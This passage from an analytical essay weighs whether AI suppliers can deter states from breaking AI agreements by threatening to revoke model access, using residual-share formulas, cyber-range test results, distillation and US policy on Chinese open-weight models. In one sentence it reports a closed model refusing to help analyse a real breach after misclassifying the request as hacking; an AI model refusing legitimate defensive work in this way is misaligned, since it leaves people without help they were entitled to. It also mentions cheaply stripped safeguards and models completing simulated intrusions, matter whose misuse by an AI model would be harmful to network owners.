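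The June order probably strengthened the political case for such projects, though it is too early to tell whether governments will pay for them. Companies seem to have stopped worrying fairly quickly. By August, analysts and investors were telling Hammond that price and performance mattered more to customers than the risk of another order. If governments persist, their new data centres and models could give them a better outside option in the 2030s.

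## At what level of capability would revocation become nearly toothless?

No single level of capability makes revocation toothless for every state, because the level depends on what the state uses AI for. In June 2026 most of Anthropic's customers could manage without Claude Fable 5 because older or cheaper models were good enough for their work. But a bank needs a model as good as the ones its competitors trade with, and a ministry needs one as good as its attackers have. Free models have already reached the level that makes revocation toothless for some uses, though there may be no such level for others.

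### Cheaper training has two effects

Training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year, because chips improve and researchers find methods that need fewer calculations. Training a program to correctly classify 93 per cent of the pictures in a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two consequences. More developers can afford any given level of performance (the access effect), and a developer that keeps spending the same amount gets a better model (the performance effect). *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020) had already described the same two effects for methods that let developers train with less data.

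Because of the performance effect, the companies with the largest budgets usually reach a new ability first. The access effect lets others reach it later, but by then the leaders can usually do more. A state that has lost its supplier can therefore expect open-weight models to do what frontier models did some months ago, but not everything they do now. How much this gap matters depends on whether the state's work requires only a fixed level of ability.

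### Work with a fixed standard

Translating tax forms, tutoring a pupil in basic algebra and fixing a simple bug are threshold benefits, which any model can provide once it is good enough. Pilz and colleagues call the point where further improvement stops being useful a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much from a better one. A leader that has reached the ceiling can't make its model any more useful for that task, while its rivals continue to catch up.

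Suppose a state has ten equally valuable jobs for AI, which require test scores of 10, 20 and so on up to 100. A frontier model that scores 95 can do nine of them, and a free model that scores 75 can do seven. If the state is cut off from the frontier model, it loses two of the nine jobs, or 22 per cent of the benefit. Once both models score 100 or more, it loses nothing, however far apart their scores are.

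The state may even save money. On cyber tasks that both models could solve every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, cost $12.50 per task, while the open DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. Those figures use the developers' prices for hosted use, so a state that ran the open model on its own chips would pay a different amount. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, described a similar gap to Axios, saying that cheaper models can do routine work well enough and cost up to 50 times less.

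Real standards are seldom as sharp as in the example. A model that gets 97 forms in 100 right may still need a clerk to check its work, while a better model might not. The list of jobs also grows. If frontier models became able to do an eleventh job that needs a score of 110, the supplier would regain some leverage until free models reached 110 too. Lambert similarly argues that if coding agents became as good as customers need, the leading companies would have to rely on inertia, customer relationships and better products for revenue, unless they found new work that only their models could do.

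### Contests have no bar to clear

In a contest, a model's value comes from doing better than an opponent. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of automated trading, where a tiny speed advantage can capture most of the profit, and lawsuits, where each side tries to defeat the other's argument. Cyber defence, weapons and research races also work largely this way.

Suppose two states compete for a prize worth 10 a year, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to the strength of its AI. With equal models, each expects to get 5. If one state is cut off and has to use a model 80 per cent as strong, it expects about 4.4, a loss of 11 per cent. In a contest that favours the stronger side more heavily, where the chances are proportional to strength raised to the fifth power, it expects about 2.5, a loss of about half. If both models then became a hundred times stronger, neither result would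 change, because the chances depend only on the ratio of the models' strengths.

A supplier gains leverage from a contest only if the state's opponents have the better model. A ministry that defends itself with a free model against criminals who use the same one hasn't fallen behind them. Some contests also favour the attacker so heavily that even the best model gives little protection. Pilz and colleagues suggest that an excellent model for predicting how proteins behave might still not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. A state cut off by its supplier would therefore lose little protection against such a toxin.

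### What the simulated break-ins show

AISI's tests of simulated break-ins show how quickly the standard can rise in a contest. In April 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step attack on its small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The open model Kimi K3 later completed it too. If this attack were the only test, breaking into networks would look like a threshold benefit that free models were about to provide.

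But AISI had meanwhile built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, follows many of the practices that security experts recommend, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. An attacking model started with a connection to the network but no account, and had to take control of the research department's Windows systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months on the network, and AISI's chief executive had expected it to hold for much longer.

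GPT-5.6 Sol failed completely and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded completely, though OpenAI released them only a little over four months apart, the first on 9 July. Open models usually lag the frontier by about that long. AISI did not report a result for any open model, but the best one would probably have failed too. In October it was six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills, which would put it behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

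The test is limited evidence about a state that has been cut off. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the ways Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-run company. No human or AI was watching for intruders, one of Windows' main protections for passwords was off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. OpenAI's safeguards were also off.

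AISI measured how well models can attack, but a law-abiding ministry mostly wants to defend itself. Attack ability still matters to a defender, who can use the best model to find and fix weaknesses in its own network before attackers have an equally good one. AISI describes the lag of open models as this kind of preparation time. A state without access to closed models loses that time, because it can start looking for weaknesses only when criminals with free models can too.

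Zero Energy is also an extreme case because a model either gets in or it doesn't. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on a wider range of problems. FrontierCyber tests whether a model can find new flaws in real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench tests whether it can carry out a whole attack. The last column below shows how much value a user would lose by going back to the older model, if value were proportional to the success rate.

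| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 78% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 56% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 54% |

A user who went back to the older model would lose nothing on FrontierCyber's "elite" problems, because neither model solved any of them. Elsewhere, the user would lose at least half of the newer model's successes. Not every new release brings such a large jump, but a state that depends on AI for security can't know in advance which ones will.

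A weaker model is still better than none. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

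Research races are less clear-cut. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), found that Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. That skill speeds up experiments, so it would help a state attempting breakout. However, Kimi K3 was behind a closed model seven months older on a test of difficult mathematics.

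### A formula for the residual share

Most states would use AI for both kinds of work, and frontier models keep adding new uses. A simple way to capture this is to suppose that the value of frontier access multiplies by a every year. The alternative lags by λ (lambda) years, so it is worth what frontier access was worth λ years ago, which is a^(−λ) times what frontier access is worth now. The residual share, the part that the alternative can't replace, is therefore

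r = 1 − a^(−λ)

If the value doubles every year and the alternative is four months behind, λ is one-third and *r* is about 21 per cent. With tenfold annual growth, the same lag raises *r* to 54 per cent. The table shows other combinations. These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured *a* for any state.

| Capability lag | Value doubles each year | Value grows fourfold | Value grows tenfold |
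|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 11% | 21% | 32% |
| 4 months | 21% | 37% | 54% |
| 7 months | 33% | 55% | 74% |
| 14 months | 55% | 80% | 93% |

In the earlier example, revocation deterred a breakout worth 50 only if the residual share was at least 56 per cent. If the value of frontier access doubles every year, reaching that share takes a lag of just over 14 months. Epoch AI has found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and by 14 months at most. If the value grows tenfold every year, a lag of a little over four months is enough. Recent estimates of the lag of open models mostly range from two to ten months, so whether revocation would deter the breakout depends heavily on how fast frontier access is gaining value.

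The level of capability doesn't appear in the formula. A supplier whose models keep gaining value at the same rate keeps the same residual share, however good the free models become. The supplier loses leverage when that growth slows. If the value rose by only 10 per cent a year, a four-month lag would leave a residual share of 3 per cent.

Steady growth of this kind may be the wrong assumption. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen linearly on its capabilities index since September 2024, by 14 points a year, though a point may not always be worth the same amount of money. If the value of access also rose linearly, from 10 to 12 in a year and then to 14 the next, a state with a four-month lag would lose about 7 per cent of that value at the start and about 3 per cent once it reached 20.

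The length of the tasks that AI can complete has grown much faster. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could handle reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. That is almost sixfold a year. If value grew equally fast, a lag of six to seven months would give a residual share of around 60 per cent, slightly more than the example needs. But a model that can handle tasks twice as long isn't necessarily worth twice as much.

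The 56 per cent also comes from an example in which the benefit stays at 10 a year. If the benefit doubled to 20 and breakout was still worth 50, a residual share of 28 per cent would be enough. But breakout would probably become more valuable too, since a state that built its own frontier model would share in the same growth.

The strength of the threat also depends on what a country uses AI for. Suppose a free model completely replaces the frontier model for routine work but leaves a residual share of 74 per cent in contests. The threat would then work only if the country got about three-quarters of its total benefit from contests. A country that uses AI mainly in schools and tax offices would be far below that threshold. One preoccupied with a hostile neighbour might be above it, but would probably also gain more from having its own frontier model.

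### When the frontier stops moving

An agreement to halt frontier AI creates a particular problem for revocation. Suppose it holds the leading companies at today's frontier, while developers behind them carry on and keep publishing their weights. After t years the free models are only λ − t years behind, and the residual share is

1 − a^(−(λ − t))

With a seven-month lag and tenfold growth, the residual share is 74 per cent on the day the freeze begins. It drops below 56 per cent in less than three months and reaches zero after the full seven, when any state can download a model as good as the one its supplier threatens to withdraw.

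The lag measures how long ago the leaders reached the followers' current level, so catching up will take longer than the lag if followers are improving more slowly than the leaders were. In July, scaling01 put Kimi K3 about four to five months behind by this measure. In the same analysis, scaling01 predicted that Moonshot and Z.ai would take almost nine months to match Claude Mythos Preview, and a forecast based on the overall Chinese trend gave 11 months.

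Those forecasts may have been too long. By early November, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the index that Raschka used, and an earlier Claude Fable had already come close to Mythos Preview by scaling01's estimate. The indexes differ, so this comparison is loose. *How far behind are open models?* identifies another source of error. The first model to pass a score has often had a lucky result, which can make closed models look further ahead than they are if testers run more of them than open ones.

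How long the supplier's lead lasts also depends on who has agreed to stop. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Many proposals would cap the computing power that developers use for training instead of limiting capability directly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that such a cap does not pause AI, because better data and algorithms keep improving the models that developers can train under it. But the cap removes the leaders' main advantage, which is being able to afford more computing power than anyone else. In Finke's hypothetical example, a country outside the agreement that had been far behind would be on roughly equal terms with the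 leading members once it acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit. Companies have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a much lower cap, of 10^24 operations. If an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 1,000 of them could complete a run of that size in a month. But the resulting model would start well behind existing closed models, which leading companies trained with far more compute. How long models trained under the cap stayed behind would depend on how fast algorithms improved. Pilz and colleagues cite research on image recognition in which the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months. At that pace, in about five years a run of 10^24 operations would be as effective as one of 10^26 is today. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, partly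 to prevent this.

Even a halt that bound everyone would not restore the leverage suppliers had already lost. If nobody could improve on the open models published before the agreement, the gap would stay as it was on the day of signing. With a four-month lag and yearly doubling before the halt, the residual share would remain at 21 per cent. That is better for the supplier than a share that falls to zero, but much less than the example needs.

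Competition would continue after rivals' models became equally capable. Pilz and colleagues note that a leader at a performance ceiling can still run more copies of its model, or faster ones. Withholding chips could therefore still hurt a state after withholding models no longer did.

### What keeps followers only months behind

If only money mattered, open models would be much further behind than they are. A follower that can spend a tenth as much on training as the leader would match today's leading model once training became ten times cheaper. In the research that Pilz and colleagues cite, chips doubled their performance per dollar about every two years. Combined with the progress in image recognition, that makes training about 3.6 times cheaper each year, so a tenfold fall would take 22 months.

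Followers do face a disadvantage of about that size. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Followers have narrowed the disadvantage partly through distillation, used loosely here to mean training one model on the outputs of a better one. Epoch AI considers the evidence patchy but guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold. If it cuts a tenfold disadvantage to a twofold one, the same calculation gives a lag of six and a half months, which is close to what testers have measured.

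Faster progress across the whole industry would shorten the lag, but it might not weaken the supplier. Suppose R is how many times more effective compute the leader has, after allowing for distillation, and that the value of a model rises with the square root of the effective compute behind it. Over one lag, effective compute grows R-fold, so value grows by a factor of √R. The residual share is then

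r = 1 − 1/√R

The speed of progress does not affect the result, because faster progress shortens the lag and raises the growth in value by amounts that cancel. A twofold advantage in effective compute gives a residual share of 29 per cent, and a tenfold advantage gives 68 per cent. The example's 56 per cent requires an advantage of about fivefold. These figures assume that value grows with the square root of compute. If it rose more steeply, the residual share would be higher. On this view, the supplier's leverage depends mainly on whether followers can close the gap in effective compute.

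Copying helps them do so. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, according to Epoch AI. After OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several companies had their own within months. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models caught up with the first leading model of each era in about half the time it had taken in the previous one. They took eight and a half months in the era of reasoning models and about five in the era of agents. If the pattern held, they would take about two and a half months in the next era, but three eras are weak evidence of a trend. By the time open models had caught up, the closed ones had also improved.

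Copying has limits, though. Leaders can copy published ideas too, and a follower that learns a new method on the day of its release may still need about three months to train a model with it. Distilled models also lose more ability the smaller they are. DeepSeek-R1 scored 80 per cent on a mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 73 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 29 per cent.

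The leading companies can also delay releasing their best models, which leaves followers with weaker ones to learn from. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 was finished 218 days before its release, and they put the comparable delay for Claude Mythos and Fable at no more than about 114 days. For a recipient with early access to unreleased models, a four-month delay would lengthen the lag from four months to eight. The residual share would rise from 21 to 37 per cent if value doubled every year, or from 54 to 78 per cent if it grew tenfold. If the supplier also withholds its best models from the recipient, it gains no leverage from them.

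Compute could widen the gap further. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, while Chinese companies are short of them. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years, and Jie Tang of Z.ai has suggested that it may be widening. So far, though, the gap has neither closed nor grown decisively, and long leads have become rare even among closed models. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 stayed at the top of its index for about a year after March 2023, and that no later model had led for much more than three months.

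AI-driven research is most likely to change this. A company with the best models and the most chips can use both to improve its next model, and its competitors can't copy work that it keeps secret. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that this advantage was noticeable at most, but expected it to grow within a few years. If the advantage lengthened the lag to a year while frontier access grew tenfold in value, the residual share would be 90 per cent. In the example, revocation would then deter a breakout worth up to 81 instead of 50.

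## Can suppliers win the leverage back, and should they?

A supplier that wants its leverage back can make the recipient's alternatives worse or its own offer better. In the running example, where American access is worth 10 a year and breakout is worth 50, the threat to revoke access works only if the alternative is worth at least 5.56 a year less than American access. US policymakers spent much of 2026 discussing how to make Chinese models less attractive. They wanted to protect American companies and networks and had no AI agreement to enforce, but the debate showed a good deal about the tools they have.

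### Washington's response to Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of training it on outputs from Anthropic's Fable and of using export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that within hours Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. Moonshot denied copying Fable. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes Lambert's view that Fable 5 had probably come out too late to help train Kimi K3.

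Officials considered using emergency economic powers and issuing an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes milder options, such as procurement rules and cybersecurity warnings, that would discourage companies from using the models without banning them.

Much of the American technology industry objected. Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and many start-ups signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which opposed "premature restrictions on open models" and didn't mention China. Just Security quotes a more direct industry appeal for continued access to open models "already available worldwide". Anthropic did not sign the letter. It opposed a blanket ban, but wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models and policies to stop Chinese companies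 from distilling American ones.

In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The report compared the models to Huawei's network equipment, which was cheap to adopt and very expensive to remove. Its 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

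Two days before that report, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, described a plan to make companies such as Airbnb disclose the Chinese models they use. Officials had still not restricted or punished the Chinese developers. Sharma notes that every limit Congress has enacted, such as an order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days, works through the government's own purchases.

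These measures would do little to weaken a foreign government's outside option, and an American open-weight programme would improve it. Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, wants the United States and its allies to release new open models on a schedule that developers can rely on. That might win customers from Moonshot, but a violator could download the American models too, so Washington would lose some of its power to punish.

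### Could a ban reach a foreign government?

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026), a Lawfare article from November, discusses what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Existing American law provides little basis for one. Placing a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what Americans can export to it, but Stout points out that it does not stop them from downloading the company's models. Z.ai is on the list, but its GLM models have still spread widely.

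Freely published software generally falls outside the export rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences for the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). The main emergency powers law exempts "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

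New legislation would face constitutional problems. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

The practical case for a ban is stronger than the legal one. Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a US ban could reach the places where most people get or run open models, which are websites such as Hugging Face and servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A determined criminal might still find a copy, but a ban would still be useful, just as gun laws are useful even though some criminals have guns.

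This argument works for an American business, which has a lot to lose and usually rents its computing power. But a government in breach of an AI agreement needs only one copy of the file, which it can get from a server in any country that ignores the ban. Kimi K3's file would fit on a large consumer hard disk. If the government has its own chips, American cloud companies can't stop it from running the model.

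### Penalising states that use rival models

The United States could also penalise foreign governments that adopt Chinese models. This would work best before any breach, because a state that has never used a Chinese service would take longer to switch after a cut-off. Malaysia's quick retreat from its DeepSeek project shows that American pressure is sometimes enough.

But such a penalty also makes the American offer worse. Suppose a state gets benefits worth 10 a year from American models and another 2 from using cheap Chinese ones for routine work. If it has to give up the Chinese models to keep the American ones, staying in the agreement is worth 10 instead of 12. The requirement therefore increases the supplier's leverage only if it lowers what the state could get after a cut-off by more than 2. That is unlikely when the alternative is an open-weight model that the state can download after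 the cut-off.

After a breach, only threats outside AI remain, and they would work just as well if the United States had never offered any AI.

### Keeping new weights unpublished

A limit on open weights has to apply before publication. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that a rigorous risk assessment should determine how openly a developer may release a model. Just Security suggests that governments test all capable models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons before allowing them on the market. Ideally, a neutral international agency would do the testing, and every government would accept its results.

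Such a limit would give the supplier more leverage the longer it lasted. Suppose the best open model is four months behind when the limit takes effect and nobody publishes a better one. In the example, if access to the frontier doubles in value every year, the lag must be about 14 months for revocation to deter breakout. The supplier would have enough leverage after about ten months, provided that closed models kept improving.

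A limit is also easier to defend than the other ways of weakening alternatives because it is meant to prevent misuse as well as to gain leverage. The House report says that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. In September 2026 an American developer found that this model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Some Chinese scholars want limits for similar reasons. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by Huang Li to forbid publishing weights that could help people make chemical or biological weapons or find flaws in computer systems.

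The main weakness of a limit on open releases is that one developer can defeat it. If five companies can each build a strong open model, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of respecting the limit for a year, the chance that all five do so is 59 per cent. A single release would improve every state's outside option, and nobody could reverse it. China's October draft, which would license open releases almost automatically, suggests that Beijing is not ready for a strict limit.

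Most of the people who would lose free models have nothing to do with breakout. A clinic in a poor country may use one because it can't afford anything else. The signatories of the July letter also argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. APEC, a Pacific economic forum that includes the United States and China, has encouraged its members to support open-source models with strong security assurance. A limit that applied only to the few models with dangerous abilities would answer much of this criticism, but it would also leave would-be violators with a good replacement for routine work.

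### A common front with China

If China joined an agreement, it could refuse to sell hosted models and chips to violators. Suppose Chinese services would replace 8 of the 10 units of benefit that a state gets from the United States, while a free model would replace only 3. A state that can turn to China loses 18 units by breaking out. If China refuses to sell, the state has only the free model and loses 63, which is more than the 50 it gains from breakout.

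The suppliers' front fails in this example once the free model is worth more than about 4.44, so a promise to withhold services has to come with some limit on open weights. China's cooperation would matter for both.

The United States and China have some basis for cooperation. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) calls open-weight governance an unusually promising subject. The article notes American press reports that misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups was on the agenda of the two leaders' summit in Beijing. But keeping dangerous models from terrorists doesn't require either government to punish a friendly state.

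*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) observed that by late July the American and Chinese governments had both signalled plans to rein in open-weight models. But Washington's plans were meant partly to protect investment in American AI companies, which is a poor basis for cooperation because it would hurt Chinese companies. Cooperation might also weaken if either government wanted something from a violator, as it did in the Nuclear Suppliers Group when Washington sought a partnership with India.

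Recipients have their own reason to object, because two suppliers that act together can demand more from a customer than either could alone. A state that can no longer play them off against each other has to trust both, and it may refuse to sign unless the agreement limits what the suppliers can demand.

### Selling more than a model

A supplier can increase what a violator would lose by adding benefits that are hard to replace. Suppose again that a Chinese model would replace 8 of the 10 units of benefit that an American one provides. If the United States adds rented computing power and technical services worth 6, and the state could replace only 2 of that elsewhere, the gap between what it receives and what it could replace grows from 2 to 6. The model accounts for only a third of that gap. The loss from revocation rises from 18 to 54, enough to deter breakout.

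Washington already has a programme that could provide such packages. *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (2025) describes an American AI Exports Program that would sell foreign countries chips, cloud services, models, security systems and applications together. Sharma judged in September 2026 that Washington's export programmes still existed more on paper than in practice.

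Whether a larger package deters breakout depends on what is in it. Chips on the recipient's territory increase what the recipient would lose if supply stopped, but they also increase the gain from breakout because they can help it train a frontier model. If that gain rose from 50 to 60, the larger package would no longer deter breakout. Rented computing power avoids much of this problem because the supplier can switch it off.

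A security guarantee would provide much more leverage, since no Chinese company can replace an American army. But a threat to withdraw troops over an AI programme might not be believable, especially if withdrawing them would also harm the United States. South Korea found a threat to withdraw troops believable enough in 1975, when the dispute was about nuclear weapons.

Bundles also increase the dependence that many governments want to escape. Sharma argues that the United States is selling closed systems to countries that want control, and that it would compete better with open models, affordable computing power and finance. Her advice is good for winning customers, but for leverage, a supplier's best package would combine an open model for routine work with rented computing power and expert help that it could still withdraw.

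### Reserving the best models for members

An inducement is worth little if a state can buy the same thing without signing. An agreement that offers access to the best American models therefore has to withhold those models from states that refuse to join or break their promises. Giving members even a few months' head start would raise the residual share considerably.

Restricting access would also give followers less to copy. According to Stout, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A model that only a few governments can use is easier to guard, although carelessness by one of them could undo much of the benefit.

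Exclusivity would make the companies lose sales to competitors. It may also encourage excluded countries to develop their own technology. Stout cites a study of a 2007 American rule restricting exports to China. The rule reduced imports of the targeted goods in the short term, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the restricted technologies.

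The United States also has to let its companies deliver what it promises. Its new framework for reviewing advanced models was still unpublished in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unresolved whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Recipients can't put much value on a promise of exclusive access if the framework may forbid companies from providing it.

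### Gaining power by promising not to use it

A supplier can also increase its leverage by giving recipients less reason to look for alternatives. Clayton and colleagues model this in financial services. A dominant country provides a global system that works better when more countries use it. Every other country can subsidise its own system and restrict use of the global one. After they have chosen, the dominant country makes demands and threatens to cut off any country that refuses.

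If the dominant country always demands as much as it can, it takes all the gains from the global system and leaves the other country no better off than it would be after a cut-off. The other country can then do better only by improving its own alternative. In the basic version of the model, every country therefore abandons the global system completely. The dominant country loses its power, and everyone is worse off than they would have been without coercion.

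If the dominant country makes a binding promise to limit its demands, other countries can keep some of the gains from the global system, so they use it and don't need to escape. The dominant country gives up part of what it could have demanded but has far more customers with something to lose. Clayton and colleagues conclude that international rules can serve a dominant power even when they restrain nobody else.

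Suppose American AI is worth 10 a year to a state and its existing alternative is worth 2. The state could spend 1 a year to raise the alternative to 6. If it expects the supplier to demand as much as possible, it will spend the money, because it would then be left with 5 after that expense instead of 2. If it trusts the supplier to ask only for restraint on frontier AI, it can save the money and get the full 10. It would then lose 8 a year instead of 4 if the supplier revoked access, and the total loss would be 72 instead of 36, which is enough to deter a breakout worth 50 when the smaller loss is not.

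The promise has to leave the supplier free to punish a real breach. The agreement could name the grounds for revocation and let an independent body decide whether a state had committed a breach. This procedure would have to be quick, because in the earlier example, two extra years of delivery after a breach were enough to make a working threat fail.

A supplier can gain more leverage by becoming reliable than by any attack on the alternatives. In the earlier example with the alternative at 4, a supplier that ended a 5 per cent yearly chance of an arbitrary cut-off would raise the state's expected loss from about 35 to 54. If that risk remained, the supplier would have to cut the alternative's value to about 1.5 to raise the loss even to 50.

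The model fits AI imperfectly. A payment system becomes more useful when others join it, whereas a language model translates a tax form equally well however many countries use it. AI has some economies of scale, since more customers can pay for more training, but a country loses less by leaving an AI supplier than by leaving a global payment system. In both cases, an unreliable supplier gives countries a reason to build alternatives.

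American policy has given other states plenty of reason to do so. The rule on closed weights would also have capped developing countries' computing power, and it lasted only from January to May 2025. After the June 2026 order against Anthropic, Sakana advertised its Fugu system as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lawfare reports that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers around the world to use open weights. Brookings (2026) advises governments to diversify suppliers and keep their systems portable. A state that follows this advice will have a better outside option whatever Washington does to Chinese models.

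### Could good alternatives make an agreement stronger?

A state may be unwilling to sign an agreement unless it has a good alternative, which the argument so far has treated as a problem. A free model limits the damage if the supplier abuses its leverage, as Dennis and colleagues feared, so the state can more safely accept the better foreign model.

Governments seem to value that protection highly. Cheung and Wang summarise Chinese legal scholars, who point out that the owner of even a domestic closed model can cut off its users. A supplier can also fail a customer unintentionally. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during its breach because an American closed model had refused to analyse the intrusion after its safeguards misclassified the request as hacking.

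A state that has an adequate free model may also have less reason to build its own. This could matter more than the weaker threat, as a variation on the earlier example shows. Suppose a state wants only a secure supply of AI. American access is worth 10 a year to it, but each year there is a 5 per cent chance that the supplier ends access permanently without cause. The state could spend 25 on a programme that gives it an equally good model from next year.

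Building its own model is worth 65 to this state, which is 90 in future services minus a cost of 25. If the state has nothing to fall back on, keeping its promise is worth only about 59, so it builds. If it has a free model worth 5 a year, keeping its promise is worth about 74, because an arbitrary cut-off would no longer leave it with nothing. Building is still worth 65, because the state's own model would replace the free one, so the state keeps its promise.

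This result depends on the supplier being unreliable. If the state could count on American access permanently, complying would be worth 90 and the free model would add nothing. The result also depends on why the state wants frontier AI. A government that wants to get ahead of a rival gains no advantage from a model that the rival can also download. It would still have a reason to break out, and the free model would still reduce the punishment's effect.

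A serious objection to the hopeful view is that open weights could also make breakout cheaper. A would-be violator can study a published model, train it further, and use it to write code or generate training data. If this reduced the cost of the state's programme from 25 to 15, building would be worth 75 and the state would break its promise after all. The free model also keeps public services running while the violator builds, which matters more the longer the programme takes.

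Cheung and Wang report that Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen. This would make sense if free models had made a frontier programme unnecessary, but also if the government wanted to train its engineers before starting one. The French AI and Digital Council called for European frontier models when good open models were already available. That is some evidence against the hopeful view that free models remove the need for frontier programmes, but an advisory body's recommendation is much weaker evidence than a budget would be.

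Spending would be more informative. Every government can download Kimi K3, but only some have enough chips to run it for their public services. If free models reduce the desire for frontier AI, countries that can run them would cut or postpone their own large training projects more often than countries that can't. The comparison would have to control for wealth, since countries with many chips can also better afford such projects.

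An experiment could measure the head start from open weights by giving two equally skilled teams the same computing budget to try to build a model better than the best open one, and letting only one team start from published weights. If that team saved a few weeks, the protective effect of free models would probably matter more for states that mainly want secure services. If it saved most of the development cost, open weights would help violators more than they reassured states that intended to comply.
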